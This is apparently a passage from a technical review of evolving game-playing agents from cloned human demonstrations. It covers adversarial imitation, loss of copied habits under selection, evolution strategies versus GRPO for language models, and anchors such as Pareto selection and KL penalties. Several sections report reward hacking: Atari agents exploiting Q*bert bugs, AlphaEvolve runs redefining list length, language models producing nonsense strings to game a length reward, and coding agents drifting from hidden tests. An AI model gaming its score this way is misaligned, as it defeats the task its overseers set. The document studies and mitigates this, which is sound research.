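$$r_m(j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_{ij},$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 if classifier $i$ mistakes the model for a genuine robot and 0 otherwise. A classifier's fitness is the average of two shares, the genuine samples it accepts and the imitations it rejects. One that accepts everything therefore gets $\frac12(1+0) = 0.5$, no better than guessing.

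In the experiments, both populations had 100 members, and each run lasted 1,000 generations. The classifiers were small recurrent networks, which can remember earlier inputs. They saw ten seconds of a robot's speed and rotation. From this data, a classifier can easily identify a robot that never changes its wheel speeds as an imitation if genuine robots sometimes spin on the spot.

In 30 runs, the average errors in the four wheel settings were between 0.01 and 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1. The evolved models also clustered as tightly as the genuine robots, with no statistically significant difference in any run. However, the controllers were very simple, and the models had the same bodies and sensors as the genuine robots.

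A learned judge can only detect differences in the information it receives. If the classifiers receive only speed and rotation, there is no selection for behaviour that affects neither. Likewise, a discriminator that receives only Mario's position could not detect that a policy holds down a useless button.

A classifier may also be inaccurate outside the evolutionary run. Li and colleagues tested the classifiers on 14,641 different models. In later generations, the classifiers with the highest fitness were only 62 to 80 per cent accurate, although the most accurate ones in the populations exceeded 95 per cent. By then nearly all the models were similar, so selection favoured classifiers that specialised in the small remaining differences. A designer who wants to reuse a classifier as a measure of style should test the whole population first.

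The gradient-based counterpart is *generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, a single discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's runs from the learner's, and its output becomes the reward for reinforcement learning.

*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes weaknesses of such discriminators. Their output is arbitrary for behaviour unlike anything they have trained on, so it can send the policy in the wrong direction. Training also suffers if the discriminator becomes perfect. The equivalent in Turing Learning would be a generation in which every classifier rejects every model, so that all models have a fitness of 0 and selection among them is random.

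*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses evolution to search for a rule that turns a discriminator's output into a reward, while gradient-based reinforcement learning trains the policies. The choice of rule affects how closely a policy imitates the expert. The best of the 200 rules tested brought the policy's behaviour 20 per cent closer to the expert's than GAIL did, measured by Wasserstein distance, and raised the normalised game score by 12.5 per cent.

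### Adversarial neuroevolution in control tasks and Shinobi III

In *Generative Adversarial Neuroevolution for Control Behaviour Imitation*, Le Clei and Bellec (2023) evolved both sides as neural networks on eight standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The demonstrators were programs trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning. All the evolved networks began with weights of zero, so there was no cloning stage.

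There were 64 policies, called generators, and 64 discriminators. In each generation, every discriminator $D$ watched one generator's run $x_G$ and one demonstrator's run $x_T$, and gave each a score between 0 and 1 for how genuine it seemed. The fitnesses were

$$\text{fit}_G = D(x_G), \qquad \text{fit}_D = D(x_T) - D(x_G).$$

The better half of each population then replaced the worse half. Since a generator met only one discriminator per generation, it could survive by being paired with one that was easily fooled. Le Clei and Bellec note that more pairings would reduce this effect but slow the process. The discriminator averages its output over all the states in a run, so a run does not get a better result just for being short, whereas with the Mario measure it can.

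The best evolved policies matched their demonstrators' scores on all eight tasks when tested from starting conditions that had not occurred during evolution. Selection never used the score. The easier tasks took fewer than 100 generations, and the harder ones up to a few thousand. Any errors the policies made did not compound enough to make them fail. This is a much better result than in the Mario study, though the tasks were simpler and the demonstrators more consistent.

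The evidence that the evolved agents behaved like their demonstrators is weaker. Le Clei and Bellec compared only final scores and how the score built up during a run. In the pole-balancing task, a policy earns the same reward at every step until the pole falls, so any two policies that keep it upright have identical score curves, even if one holds the cart almost still and the other swings it from side to side.

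In an earlier thesis, *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks To Imitate Human Behaviour In Shinobi III*, Le Cleï (2021) applied the method to human players, evolving agents to imitate two people playing the first few seconds of a side-scrolling ninja game. The players were not trying to maximise their scores, and agents evolved for score behaved quite differently from them. The experiments used populations of 10 to 640 and ran for up to 48 hours. In some of them, mutation could also add or remove parts of a network.

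Le Cleï describes the best imitation of one player as almost indistinguishable from the original. This player ran to the right, struck the first enemy once, ignored one in a tree and struck the next, without ever jumping or throwing anything. The researchers looked at three policies from each population, chose the video closest to the human and rated it on their own ten-step scale. They knew which player each policy was meant to imitate, and no outside viewers took part.

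## How a fitness function changes imitated behaviour

A designer who evolves a clone for task fitness wants its behaviour to change, because it does not yet play well enough. Some of the changes may be unwelcome. A change in copied behaviour that optimisation causes and the designer did not want is a *distortion*, and there is a simple argument that designers should expect distortions:

1. The fitness function leaves out something the designer values about the demonstrator's play.
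2. Some variants of the clone give up part of it and score higher.
3. Selection finds these variants and multiplies them.
4. Nothing puts back what they have lost.

If all four premises hold, the copied behaviour fades as evolution continues. But each of them is sometimes false.

### A garrison that leaves its city

Imagine a population of clones of a Legion II player who always keeps a legion inside each city. In 5 per cent of the candidates, a mutation sends the garrison out to chase barbarians. These candidates score 1.2 and the others 1.0. (The numbers are invented, and higher is better here, unlike in the real game.) Under fitness-proportional selection, a candidate's expected number of children is proportional to its score. If $p_t$ is the variant's share of generation $t$ and there is no further mutation, its expected share of the next generation is

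$$p_{t+1} = \frac{1.2\,p_t}{1.2\,p_t + 1.0\,(1-p_t)}.$$

The ratio of variants to faithful clones therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation.

| Generation | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates whose garrison leaves | 5% | 25% | 67% | 93% |

The change in any single generation does not look alarming. In the first, the share rises from 5 to 5.9 per cent. A designer who watches only the average score sees it climb from 1.01 to 1.19 over successive generations and has no reason to suspect a problem.

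How quickly the variant spreads depends on the ratio of the scores, which is partly an arbitrary result of how the designer writes the fitness function. If every candidate gets ten extra points for finishing the game, the scores become 11.2 and 11.0, and the variant's share after 30 generations is only 8 per cent. Selection by rank isn't affected by such bonuses, but it can spread a variant much faster. For example, an algorithm might keep the better half of the population and fill the next generation with two copies of each survivor. If the scores contain no noise, the variant's share then doubles every generation and reaches 100 per cent in the fifth, even if its advantage is only 0.001.

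Chance can also eliminate the best player. In a population of 20, 5 per cent is a single candidate, in this case the best one. If the algorithm draws 20 parents independently, that candidate has no children in 29 per cent of cases, and its line eventually dies out about two times in three.

### When the premises fail

A fitness function can capture everything important. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single number can rank the outcomes of a particular task perfectly. Pezzotti wanted his Blood Bowl bot to win, so losing imitated habits was not a problem for him. But designers who care about style often leave it out of the score. In a table of 23 applications of neuroevolution to games, Risi and Togelius describe the fitness in ten as "performance alone".

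A score that is adequate for the clone can become inadequate later, because a changing policy can move into situations where the evaluation is no longer reliable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies this as a key cause of trouble. For example, distance covered is a fair measure for karts that all drive round the track, but not once a mutation produces a kart that shuttles back and forth on the fastest straight.

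Giving up an imitated habit does not always improve the score. In Legion II, selection for score worked against the stricter guarding doctrine but favoured the looser one.

Evolution can select a better-scoring variant only if mutation produces it. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) evolved networks of 1.7 million weights to play eight Atari games. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 noisy copies of the current network, played one game with each, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. In the submarine game Seaquest, most runs ended with a submarine that dived to the sea floor and fired left and right until it ran out of oxygen. A policy that surfaced for air could have gone on scoring, but evolution did not find one, presumably because small changes to the existing policy did not help. For the same reason, a copied habit would persist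 if only a large change in behaviour could improve the score.

If a small change to the imitated behaviour raises its score, the algorithm can find that change without a model of why it scores well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that selecting for high scores can be enough to make a rare error common.

The last premise holds for sequential hybrids but not for every design. In Legion II, supervised training kept pulling the networks back towards the recordings, and several other methods can keep a policy close to its demonstrator.

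### Corrected mistakes and lost habits

The argument groups together at least five kinds of departure from the demonstrator: corrections of mistakes, loss of habits that lower the score, random drift in traits that do not affect it, loss of variety, and exploitation of flaws in the scoring.

Designers evolve a clone to correct its faults. Coevolution made the chess program stronger, so it must have fixed some. Fixing errors in copying would have brought the program closer to the grandmasters, while fixing the grandmasters' own mistakes would have taken it further away. Whether a designer wants to fix the imitated players' mistakes depends on the program's purpose. A sparring partner for beginners, for example, needs to keep making beginners' mistakes.

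The garrison is an example of a habit lost because it lowers the score, and the same thing seems to have happened for a while in at least one Legion II run. A score can also reward the player for departing from what it is supposed to do. In their Atari experiments, Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that their policies concentrated on whatever earned the most points, sometimes neglecting the game's main objective. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and then went to the place where enemies appear, to collect points for killing them. It did not react when the invincibility ran out.

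However, these policies started from random weights, so they had no copied habits to lose. The chess experiment could have provided direct evidence, but nobody measured the program's agreement with the grandmasters after coevolution. A good test would also restore the missing habit by forcing the garrison to stay at home. If that lowers the score, selection would have favoured policies without the habit, but if the score stays the same, the habit probably disappeared by chance.

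### Drift in traits that do not affect the score

Suppose half of a population hesitates before jumping, half does not, and hesitation has no effect on the score. If each child copies a randomly chosen parent, one of the two groups will still disappear. This takes about 14 generations on average with ten candidates, as in the chess program's coevolution, and about 1,400 with 1,000 candidates. Mutation adds to the drift, because selection does not correct changes that don't affect the score.

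The best measurements of such drift come from language models, which predict the next word of a text. Developers first train them on human-written text, which makes them similar to clones, and then optimise them for a reward, usually with gradient-based reinforcement learning. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies instead and needed only 30 perturbed copies of the model per update to adjust billions of weights.

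Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, worked out how far such a model drifts. If changing a certain weight has no effect on the reward, the perturbed models' scores contain no information about it, and each update just adds noise to that weight. With step size $\alpha$, population size $N$ and $d$ such weights, the expected squared distance from the starting point after $T$ updates is

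$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T - \theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\, T\, d}{N}.$$

The experiment had $\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$ and about 4 billion weights. If none of the weights mattered, the formula would predict a distance of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so almost all of the movement was a random walk and only a tiny part was useful learning.

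The comparison was with GRPO, a gradient-based method that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. At the same two stages of training, GRPO had moved the model only 1.0 and 1.8.

Distance in weights does not directly measure change in behaviour, but a narrow behavioural test can also miss drift. *CapTrack* (2026) examined several ways of training language models further and found particularly strong drift in their robustness and default behavioural preferences, which a test of factual knowledge alone would have missed. These results do not show whether the drift came from chance or selection, since a preference may change because the training rewarded the change.

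### Loss of variety

People often do the same thing in more than one way. Suppose a demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left 60 per cent of the time and on the right 40 per cent, and that going left earns 1.01 points and going right 1.00. A policy that goes left with probability $q$ earns $1.00 + 0.01q$ points on average, so the best policy always goes left. An optimiser that runs for long enough will replace the demonstrator's mixture with a single choice, even if the gain is tiny. The exception is a game in which mixing earns points because opponents can exploit predictable play.

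AlphaGo is a well-known example, although it used gradient-based reinforcement learning. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network on expert human games until it predicted 57 per cent of the experts' moves. They then trained a copy further by having it play earlier versions of itself. When neither network searched ahead, the copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original.

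AlphaGo's tree search used a policy network to decide which moves were worth exploring, and the original clone did this better than the stronger network optimised by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. AlphaGo also had to estimate who would win from a given position, and these estimates were better when they were based on the optimised network's play.

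Evolution strategies may narrow a policy less. Researchers usually measure this narrowing in language models with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model answers each of two questions correctly half the time, while another always answers one correctly and never the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent, but the first model's pass@10 is 99.9 per cent and the second's is still 50.

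Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained three models on school mathematics using evolution strategies and GRPO, with equal computation for each method, and tested them on six tasks. In 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task, pass@16 and pass@32 were lower after GRPO than before training. Evolution strategies slightly raised the average pass@32 of all three models.

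A higher pass@32 score doesn't always mean that a model knows more. One of the largest gains was on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, where a Llama model's score rose from 90.4 to 95.5 per cent under evolution strategies and fell to 88.4 under GRPO. Random guessing would score almost 100 per cent with 32 attempts, so pass@32 on this test mostly measures how varied a model's answers are. That is relevant here, but it makes the gain weaker evidence of better reasoning.

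*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Evolution strategies typically matched reinforcement learning at two samples and outperformed it at larger numbers. With enough samples, some models trained with reinforcement learning did worse than their untrained versions. Hayes works in the same laboratory as Qiu. For the largest models, the comparison also used reinforcement-trained versions published by other groups, so the training conditions differed. The results of Ba and colleagues, who work at other institutions, make the finding more credible.

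A likely explanation is that GRPO directly increases the probability of each answer that earned a good reward, and answers that are already probable are sampled more often, so they have more chances to earn one. Evolution strategies shift the weights towards regions where many slightly different models score well on average, which puts less pressure on the model to make any single answer more probable.

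### Exploiting flaws in the score

An optimiser may also raise the score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, a problem called *reward hacking*. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found two examples in Q\*bert, an arcade game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies chase them.

In one solution, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It repeatedly waited until an enemy was next to it and then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it earned back the life the agent had just lost.

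The other solution exploited a bug. The agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms in a seemingly random pattern. The game did not advance to the next level, but the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, reports that the game's original developers had not known about the bug, though they had worked on a different version.

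The trick was unreliable. The researchers ran evolution three times and tested each final policy in 30 games. The average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The policy that had found the bug exploited it in only 8 of its 30 games, so its average score was far from its score in a typical game.

The policies in these runs did not start as clones either. A clone would probably not use this exploit, since the people it copied did not know about it. But the agent had to complete the first level before it could trigger the bug, so evolution might find the exploit sooner from a competent clone than from random weights. Good demonstrations therefore don't necessarily protect against reward hacking and may even help evolution find more exploits.

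Some exploits appear quickly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an attempt to evolve a system that stops a landing aircraft by braking a cable attached to its hook. The engineer expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the simulation's calculation broke down, and they would not have stopped a real aircraft safely. Because the paper collects surprising cases rather than uneventful runs, it cannot be used to estimate how often such exploits appear.

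The evidence on how often reward hacking occurs is somewhat better for AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites computer programs and an evolutionary algorithm selects among them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that reward hacking was a frequent failure. One user's run produced a new type of list that changed the meaning of "length". An automated critic warned users about common loopholes before evolution began, but new hacks still emerged regularly. As a comparison, *SpecBench* (2026) found that in AI coding agents, the gap between the score available to the optimiser and a hidden test score grew as optimisation continued.

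### Reward hacking under evolution and gradient methods

Evolutionary and gradient-based methods can both exploit a bad score, so the choice between them matters only if one does it more. Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies exploit bad scores less. They trained a language model with 7 billion weights to give short answers. The reward was highest when the answer had the same number of characters as the shortest correct one. For the question "Name one primary color", the target was "Red", but any three characters would have earned the full reward.

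GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols. A *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from the original model's, prevented this if it was strong enough. Evolution strategies produced no nonsense without this penalty. The table shows averages over four runs. The last column gives the KL divergence from the original model, which would be 0 if the trained model's answers had not changed.

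| Method | KL penalty | Nonsense in some runs | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | yes | 0.867 | 0.861 |
| GRPO | 0.01 | yes | 0.871 | 1.354 |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | no | 0.911 | 1.591 |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | no | 0.881 | 1.384 |
| Evolution strategies, less noise | none | no | 0.889 | 0.274 |
| Evolution strategies, more noise | none | no | 0.919 | 0.813 |

The two rows for evolution strategies cover only eight runs. None of them produced a hack, but with so few runs the true rate of hacking could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Qiu and colleagues also left the hacked models out of the averages, which may be why GRPO without a penalty seems to have changed the model least.

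Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the way evolution strategies optimise the average reward of many perturbed models. Suppose an ordinary way of answering scores 5 and survives 90 per cent of perturbations, while a hack scores 10 but survives only 20 per cent, and a model scores 0 when its behaviour does not survive. The averages are 4.5 and 2, so evolution strategies favour the ordinary answers. If the hack survived 60 per cent of perturbations, its average would be 6 and they would favour the hack. If Qiu and colleagues are right, the method would protect against fragile hacks but not robust ones. They acknowledge that they do not yet have direct evidence for this mechanism. The Q\*bert bug shows that evolution strategies can exploit a flawed score.

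### The dispute over forgetting

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that evolution strategies preserved less of what a model could already do than GRPO did, although the low KL divergence had suggested they might preserve more. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 200 arithmetic puzzles from the Countdown task and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, an unrelated benchmark. Under evolution strategies, the puzzle score levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, eventually by about 10 per cent from its best value. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

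Abdi and colleagues also disagree with Qiu and colleagues about which method learns better. In Qiu and colleagues' 2025 study, the same model solved 37.3 per cent of Countdown puzzles after training with evolution strategies and at most 14.8 per cent after GRPO. Abdi and colleagues got 53.0 per cent with evolution strategies and 56.4 per cent with GRPO. The large difference between the two GRPO results suggests that the earlier comparison used a poorly performing version of GRPO.

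Hoy and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn. They used 100 updates per task because, with 300, evolution strategies badly damaged performance on the earlier tasks. They also tested the model on two benchmarks outside the training. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent under evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 per cent under GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, accuracy rose from 79.7 to 81.9 per cent under evolution strategies and fell to 78.4 per cent under GRPO.

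They could also reconcile the early findings. After the first task, evolution strategies had changed the model's answers on that task slightly less than GRPO had, in line with the 2025 result. But later training also changed its answers on other tasks. Averaged over three repetitions, this change was 53 per cent as large as the change on the trained task under evolution strategies, and 23 per cent as large under GRPO. The repetitions varied so much that the size of this difference is very uncertain.

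Ba and colleagues object that large weight changes need not cause forgetting. Evolution strategies moved their models' weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. When they reset the smallest changes, which made up 78 to 93 per cent of the total, the models performed about as well on the trained task as before. They attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues found to overfitting on a small training set. Hoy and colleagues also used only 200 examples per task, so their results are consistent with this explanation.

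Ba and colleagues' evidence for preserved abilities depends on the measure. On the five tasks outside the training, evolution strategies kept more variety: average pass@32 rose by 0.2 to 2.2 points, whereas it fell by 0.1 to 1.6 points under GRPO. But GRPO was better at giving the right answer the first time, raising the accuracy of single answers by 0.7 to 2.3 points, compared with a change of −0.5 to +1.5 points under evolution strategies.

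These results may not carry over to games. None of the studies measured whether a model still resembled a particular demonstrator, and all of the models were much larger than the networks in most of the game experiments. The Mario network has only a few hundred weights, and a larger share of them probably affects the score, so each random change would be more likely to alter how Mario plays.

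## Keeping the optimised player close to the demonstrator

To stop selection from removing copied habits, a designer can add an *anchor*, which is any term, constraint or procedure that keeps the optimised policy close to the clone or the demonstrations. Supervised training in every generation, as in Legion II, is one anchor. Other anchors change what the algorithm selects for, what a candidate can do, or how long evolution runs.

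### Adding resemblance to the score

A weighted sum is the easiest anchor to program. If $S$ is a candidate's task fitness and $R$ its resemblance fitness, the algorithm selects on

$$F = wS + (1-w)R,$$

where $w$ lies between 0 and 1. This takes one extra measurement per candidate and no change to the algorithm.

Choosing $w$ is difficult because score and resemblance have different units. The right weight can also change during a run. If the candidates' scores differ by about 10 points in the first generations and by 1,000 later, a $w$ that balanced the two objectives at the start will end up giving resemblance almost no influence. Dividing each measure by its standard deviation in the current population prevents this. But if all the candidates resemble the demonstrator about equally well, the division magnifies differences that are too small to matter.

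Experienced designers can get such weights badly wrong. In *Generating Behavior-Diverse Game AIs with Evolutionary Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues had professional game designers set the reward weights for an agent that should win at Pong while moving its paddle constantly. The agent trained with these weights by gradient-based reinforcement learning moved in 91 per cent of frames but averaged −9.9 points, a clear loss. A hybrid of evolution and gradient-based reinforcement learning tuned the weights automatically and produced an agent that moved in 95 per cent of frames and averaged 15.2 points. A designer who weighs score against resemblance to a demonstrator faces the same problem, although neither of these agents imitated anyone.

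There are also compromises that no weight can find. Suppose a population contains three candidates, with both measures scaled from 0 to 100.

| Candidate | Score | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 10 | 90 |
| Compromise | 45 | 45 |
| Optimised for score | 90 | 10 |

The weighted sums are $90 - 80w$ for the clone, 45 for the compromise and $10 + 80w$ for the candidate optimised for score. At $w = 0.5$ the clone and the optimised candidate both get 50, and at any other weight one of them gets more than 50, so the compromise never wins, although a designer might well prefer it. If the compromise had 55 on both measures, it would win only for weights between about 0.44 and 0.56.

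### Pareto selection

*Multiobjective selection* treats each measure as a separate objective. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

All three candidates in the table are on the front. The clone scores lower than the compromise, and the optimised candidate resembles the demonstrator less than the compromise does. A fourth candidate with a score of 40 and a resemblance of 45 would not be on the front, because the compromise dominates it.

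The most common algorithm of this kind, NSGA-II, sorts the whole population into layers. It finds the front, sets those candidates aside, and repeats this with the rest until every candidate belongs to a layer. It then fills the next generation from the first layer downwards. If the last layer it reaches has too many candidates to fit, it keeps those whose objective values are furthest from their neighbours', so that the survivors cover a range of trade-offs.

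Schrum and Miikkulainen (2008), in *Constructing Complex NPC Behavior via Multi-Objective Neuroevolution*, compared Pareto selection with a weighted sum. They evolved groups of 15 monsters to attack an opponent that swings a bat. The monsters had to help one another do damage, avoid the bat and stay alive, and the opponent moved on to a harder strategy whenever they mastered the current one. Within 300 generations, the monsters beat all three strategies in 26 of 30 runs with Pareto selection, compared with 16 of 30 with the weighted sum.

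The test was fair to the weighted sum, which used standardised scores and hand-chosen weights of 2, 1 and 0.5. With equal weights it did poorly. However, all three objectives measured some kind of success, so the experiment supports Pareto selection for conflicting objectives in general but does not test it with resemblance to the demonstrator as an objective.

In *Robust player imitation using multiobjective evolution*, Van Hoorn, Togelius and colleagues (2009) apply the idea to imitation in a modern racing game. They argue that earlier ways of learning a player's behaviour either generalise poorly to new environments and noisy perceptions or fail to reproduce the behaviour in enough detail. They propose evolving drivers with objectives for both progress in the race and similarity to the recorded player.

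Pareto selection does not depend on the order of the objectives, unlike the cascading elitism of the earlier racing models. It can keep a driver that copies the player perfectly until it crashes, a driver that laps quickly in its own style, and any driver in between that neither of them dominates.

Which players survive selection still depends on how the designer measures similarity. Agapitos, Togelius and colleagues, in *Generating Diverse Opponents with Multiobjective Evolution*, noticed that evolved drivers flick the steering back and forth, while people hold it steadier. They therefore selected for progress, few wall collisions and few steering changes in a population of 500. The drivers that got furthest still changed direction constantly and often hit the walls. To get careful driving, the researchers had to reward more frequent switching between accelerating and braking, which they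 describe as less human-like. The resulting car avoided the walls but drove slowly.

A Pareto front can therefore contain steady drivers and fast drivers without containing a steady, fast one. Adding objectives to describe the player's style more fully also makes it harder to select between candidates, because one is less likely to dominate another. If two candidates have unrelated random values on $n$ objectives, the chance that one of them dominates the other is $2^{1-n}$. That is 50 per cent with two objectives, 25 per cent with three and 0.2 per cent with ten, when almost every candidate is on the front.

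Pareto selection also keeps candidates that exploit bugs. A candidate that has found a bug worth a million points has the highest score in the population, so no other candidate can dominate it, however little it resembles the demonstrator. When the run ends, the designer has to choose between it and the good compromises, but this is easier than setting $w$ in advance because the designer can watch the candidates play.

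### Matching the human's score or stopping early

A designer can also reduce the pressure on copied habits by rewarding scores close to the human's, as Bryant and Miikkulainen suggested for Legion II. If $\bar S$ is a candidate's average score and $S_h$ the human's, the fitness is

$$F = -\,|\bar S - S_h|.$$

Penalising the difference between a variant's score and the human's requires only the human's score, which most games record. A variant that scores far above the human loses fitness, which discourages exploits that inflate the score. But very different ways of playing can produce the same score. If the score is distance covered, for example, a kart could match the human by driving twice as fast for half the time and then stopping.

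The designer also has to average a candidate's scores before comparing them with the human's average. Suppose the human scores 50 in half the games and 150 in the other half. A candidate that does the same is 50 points from the human's average in every game, while one that always scores 100 matches it exactly. A fitness function that penalised the distance in each game would favour the second candidate, even though the first one's scores follow the human's pattern.

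A target score does not restore habits the player has already lost or protect against random drift. Stopping evolution early limits both the loss of habits and the drift. The only drawback is missing the improvement that later generations would have brought. In principle, the designer can decide when to stop by checking how often the player's actions match the demonstrator's on held-out recordings.

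However, early stopping cannot control which traits change first. Suppose that in each generation selection moves a trait with a large effect on the score 10 per cent of the remaining way to its highest-scoring value, and a trait with a small effect 1 per cent of the way. After 20 generations, the first has moved 88 per cent of the way and the second 18 per cent. Stopping then largely preserves the habits that hardly matter for winning. The large early changes may correct the clone's worst mistakes, as the designer wants, but an exploit that raises the score would spread just as fast.

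### Evolution under human-like limits

Another option is to leave the fitness function unchanged and restrict what the candidates can do. The best-known example is UT^2, a bot for the first-person shooter Unreal Tournament 2004. Its developers built it for BotPrize, a competition to create bots that pass for human players.

In *UT^2*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen describe a bot with eleven behaviours ranked by priority, such as getting unstuck, picking up a weapon, fighting and exploring. At each moment, the bot follows the highest-ranked behaviour whose conditions hold. Evolution produced the movements for fighting, recordings of humans supplied much of the movement around the level, and the developers wrote most of the rest by hand.

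The fighting network evolved from small random networks rather than from a clone. NSGA-II selected networks on damage dealt, damage received and collisions with the scenery, none of which measured resemblance to the demonstrator. The network could choose only among a few movements, such as approaching the opponent, retreating, sidestepping or standing still, and the bot always faced its opponent while moving or standing.

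Hand-written filters then overruled choices that the developers considered typical of bots. For instance, the bot could not retreat with a wall directly behind it or stand still when threatened at close range. Its aim became less accurate when it or its target moved and when the target was far away. Judges in earlier competitions had said that too much skill made a player look like a bot. Perfect aim would also have made it easy to raise the damage score.

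To explore, the bot followed the nearest path recorded by individual players, who had run around each level without enemies, collecting items. It also followed these paths to free itself when simple scripted movements failed. In a test with ten runs per condition, the bot generally spent the least time stuck when it used the recordings for both purposes. Unlike cloning, this method repeats the recorded positions without learning a policy from them, so it works only in levels where someone has made recordings.

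UT^2 combines imitation and evolution by giving each its own part of the game. Selection cannot distort the recorded paths, because the evolving network does not control them. This division works well when the designer can say in advance which behaviour has to look human and which has to be effective. It would not help to imitate a player whose style lies in how they fight.

*UT^2 Game Bot Judged More Human Than Human* (University of Texas at Austin, 2012) reports Miikkulainen's conclusion that the network evolved for performance already acted much like a human, so the team did not need resemblance to recordings as a second objective. But the network evolved under human-like limits. Without a comparison bot that lacked those limits, it is impossible to tell how much of the resemblance came from them and how much from evolution.

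Limits of this kind also block only the behaviour that the designer foresaw. Evolution can still produce odd combinations of the behaviours they allow.

### Bots rated more human than humans

In BotPrize, the judges play in the match and use a special gun to mark opponents as human or bot. A player's *humanness rating* is the percentage of these judgements that mark the player as human. In 2010, UT^2 came second among the bots with 27.3 per cent, while the least convincing human got 35.5 per cent.

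In 2012, two bots passed the 50 per cent needed for the main prize. UT^2 got 51.9 per cent and Mihai Polceanu's *MirrorBot*, which mirrored the behaviour of other players, got 52.2 per cent. New Atlas reports that the four human players averaged 41.4 per cent.

These percentages are based on very few judgements. In *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen report 27 judgements of UT^2 and 23 of MirrorBot, so judges took UT^2 for a human 14 times and MirrorBot 12 times. With one fewer "human" vote, either bot would have missed the 50 per cent mark. If the judgements were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for UT^2 runs from about 34 to 69 per cent, so the bot may have been less or more convincing than the average human. The third-placed bot's 36.0 per cent is also within that range.

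The bots beat the humans only on average. The best human got 53.3 per cent, slightly more than either bot, and a second passed 50. Since the human average was 41.4, the other two must have averaged only about 30 per cent, so the judges apparently took them for bots most of the time.

If judges could always tell humans from bots, humans would be rated 100 per cent and bots 0. Real people were rated about 41 per cent, so the judges' idea of human play was wrong more often than right. An exact copy of an average participant would also have been rated about 41 per cent, so an algorithm that selected for a higher rating would move its candidates away from how these people played and towards what the judges expected of a person.

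The 2012 result still shows progress, since the bots had closed a gap that separated them from every human two years earlier. But it does not show that UT^2 played like the people who recorded its paths, because nobody compared them. The organisers added spectator ratings when the competition returned in 2014. TechRaptor's *Unreal Turing Test BotPrize Teaches Us Advanced NPC Behaviour* reports that MirrorBot won again, three percentage points behind the most convincing human.

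### A penalty for leaving the clone

A *divergence penalty* uses the clone itself as the anchor. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the clone gives to action $a$ in some state, $q(a)$ the optimised policy's probability and $r(a)$ the reward. The policy should maximise

$$U(q) = \sum_a q(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence of the policy from the clone, and $\beta$ sets how much reward a unit of divergence costs.

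The best policy has a simple form. Define

$$\hat q(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b p(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(a) = \beta \ln\frac{\hat q(a)}{p(a)} + \beta \ln Z$. Putting this into $U(q)$ cancels $p(a)$ and leaves

$$U(q) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{\hat q(a)}.$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of $q$ from $\hat q$. It is never negative and is zero only when $q = \hat q$, so $\hat q$ is the optimum. It multiplies each action's cloned probability by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

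Suppose the clone chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Their rewards are 1, 1.2 and 5, and the third action is an exploit.

| | First action | Second action | Exploit | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 60% | 39% | 1% | 1.12 | 0 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 54% | 39% | 7% | 1.35 | 0.07 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 37% | 29% | 34% | 2.40 | 0.92 |
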